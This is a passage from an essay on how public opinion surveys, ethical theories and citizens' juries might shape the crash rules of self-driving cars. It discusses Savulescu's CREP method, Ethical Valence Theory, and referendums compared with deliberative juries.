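One defence is to give less weight to theories with little support. Savulescu and colleagues mostly favour theories that have withstood decades of criticism from philosophers, but suggest that when these conflict, deliberators can weight them by how well they capture public views. The survey results would then count twice, as the preferences being tested and in the weights of the theories used to test them. A popular preference would raise the weight of the theories that support it, and then pass because of that added weight.

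### What the survey can still change

Suppose the deliberators have agreed on a list of theories. The survey then matters in some cases and not in others:

| | Most people support the preference | Most people oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| All the theories support it | Adopt it | Adopt it |
| The theories disagree | It has some claim to shape policy | It has little claim, and none if most theories also reject it |
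| All the theories reject it | Dismiss it | Dismiss it |

Public opinion changes the result only when the theories disagree. Savulescu and colleagues say they have no "ready recipe" for those cases, where some theories support a popular preference and others reject it. In 2025 Savulescu still described deciding whether to change a theory or an intuition as work to be done.

The best answer is that most disputed questions about crashes are of this kind. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* describes the philosopher Norman Daniels's view that any theory of justice is too general to settle real disputes over scarce healthcare. If he is right, somebody has to choose among the policies that reasonable theories permit. An official who makes that choice by following a well-conducted survey has a better claim to legitimacy than one who follows personal taste, though public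 support would not make the chosen policy correct.

Savulescu's work on ventilators shows how this might happen. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and Dominic Wilkinson designed a procedure that had to begin with patients' chances of survival and how long they would need a ventilator. Ventilating ten patients who each have an 80% chance of survival saves about eight of them, while ventilating ten with a 20% chance saves about two. Later steps, such as a lottery or priority for the young, were optional. Savulescu and Wilkinson made saving more people mandatory partly because it was the strongest relevant preference in the Moral Machine. Using this preference helped them set priorities among competing values, but it also meant applying answers about car crashes to hospital patients.

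A survey can also reveal considerations that the theories leave out. For a utilitarian, 41 years of life are better than 40, all else being equal. The respondents who tossed a coin suggested that small differences should not decide who lives, and deliberators can look for reasons for or against that view.

The survey could also be used to test ethical theories if CREP let deliberators revise them, as Rawls's method does. For example, 98% of respondents would send a lifeboat to save five people rather than toss a coin between five and one, which is some evidence against strict egalitarianism. Savulescu and colleagues come close to using the survey this way when they object that the Kantian result on numbers is wildly at odds with public preferences.

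Without a formula for making decisions, people need some other protection against arbitrary ones. Daniels and James Sabin proposed four conditions for healthcare decisions. Officials must publish their reasons, fair-minded people must be able to recognise those reasons as relevant, there must be a way to appeal, and regulation must enforce the first three conditions. A transport ministry could adopt the same conditions for crash rules. It would then have to publish the theories it consulted and the weight it gave each, and road users could challenge both.

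### Claims and valences

CREP combines ethical theory and public opinion before anyone programs the car. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the AV Ethics Project, instead proposes software that represents the two separately and combines them when the car makes a decision. The researchers want a policy acceptable enough for people to trust and adopt, but moral enough not to reproduce people's worst inclinations.

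In the Ethical Valence Theory of Evans and colleagues, every road user has a **claim** not to be harmed, which represents what morality requires and is stronger the more serious the likely injury. Each also has a **valence**, which represents what the public will accept and depends on how the person fits criteria the designers chose. Suppose a car can either hit a pedestrian, who would probably die, or hit a barrier, which would probably break the passenger's arm. The pedestrian has the stronger claim, but passengers may expect their own car to favour them, so designers can give them a higher valence. Whether a higher valence should ever outweigh a more serious injury depends on the policy, and Evans and colleagues deliberately leave open which policy is right.

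The separation would let an inspector make all the valences equal and see which of the car's decisions change, to find out where public opinion made the difference. But somebody still has to choose the criteria. Evans and colleagues mention age and social status as possibilities, but note that the German commission's rules seem to exclude nearly everything except types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians.

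Their design also draws on a version of contractualism that does not let the car add different people's claims together. Under this version, five pedestrians' risks of a broken leg cannot together outweigh one pedestrian's risk of death. Contractualism was, however, one of the two theories that Savulescu and colleagues relied on to justify counting the number of people affected, so a designer who says that a car follows "contractualism" has not specified whether that number matters.

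### Referendums and citizens' juries

In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026) compare CREP with a referendum, which is simpler to run. Their example is whether people's responsibility for their own illness should affect their access to healthcare. They argue that a referendum produces a coarse result that hides voters' reasons and may let a majority oppress a minority. With CREP, researchers can ask why people hold a view and under what conditions, screen the answers for prejudice, and take disagreement into account in the policy. They conclude that CREP can provide stronger substantive legitimacy than a referendum.

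The point about detail is persuasive, because a yes-or-no vote on whether cars may consider age could not distinguish voters who would always spare the younger person from those who would do so only when the gap is 70 years. The conclusion about legitimacy is more doubtful. It is argued rather than tested against what citizens accept, and one of its authors helped to invent CREP. Voters in a referendum can see that their votes counted, whereas in CREP a small group decides which preferences are prejudiced and which theories are reasonable. A citizen whose view the group screens out may not regard the result as more legitimate than a referendum's.

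Citizens' juries should narrow this gap, since ordinary people hear evidence and discuss it before the experts decide. But jurors may end up with views that the rest of the public does not share. *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation* cites British Columbia, where a citizens' assembly deliberated for 11 months and recommended a new electoral system, which then failed in a referendum. A majority voted for it, but not the required 60%. Small juries are also unreliable as samples. With 20 jurors picked at random, the share who support a rule can differ from the population's by about 22 percentage points through chance alone.

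Published results from public discussions of automated driving mostly concern trust rather than whom a car should spare. *Engaging citizens in driverless mobility* (Chng, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports on dialogues with 945 people in 15 cities in North America, Europe and Asia. Participants were optimistic about driverless transport, but trusted and accepted vehicles less as automation increased. Missions Publiques' *International Citizens’ Dialogue on Driverless Mobility* describes a programme from 2018 to 2021 that included a citizens' jury and discussions about future scenarios, trust and policy. In Britain, the consultancy Reed Mobility surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops to find "ethical red lines" for self-driving vehicles, according to PAVE's *Self-driving but guided by people*. The Rees Jeffreys Road Fund (2023) reports that trust was the most important factor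 in whether people would accept self-driving vehicles.

A citizens' jury in Brussels considered a problem closer to choosing victims, which was how to ration electricity during a shortage. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) describe how about 20 residents discussed an imaginary AI system that would do the rationing. The jurors listed which households should have priority, which values mattered and what conditions the system should meet. Pop Stefanija and Heyman think it may be the only citizens' jury so far about a particular AI technology under development.

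They found that the jury gave people without technical expertise a real say and helped them make sense of the issue together. But its format limited the problems jurors could raise, and its output risked resembling the general principles experts already produce. A jury on crash rules could have the same trouble if its organisers asked only whom the car should hit. Some jurors would probably want lower speeds, or no driverless cars near schools, and the organisers would have to decide beforehand whether to accept such answers.
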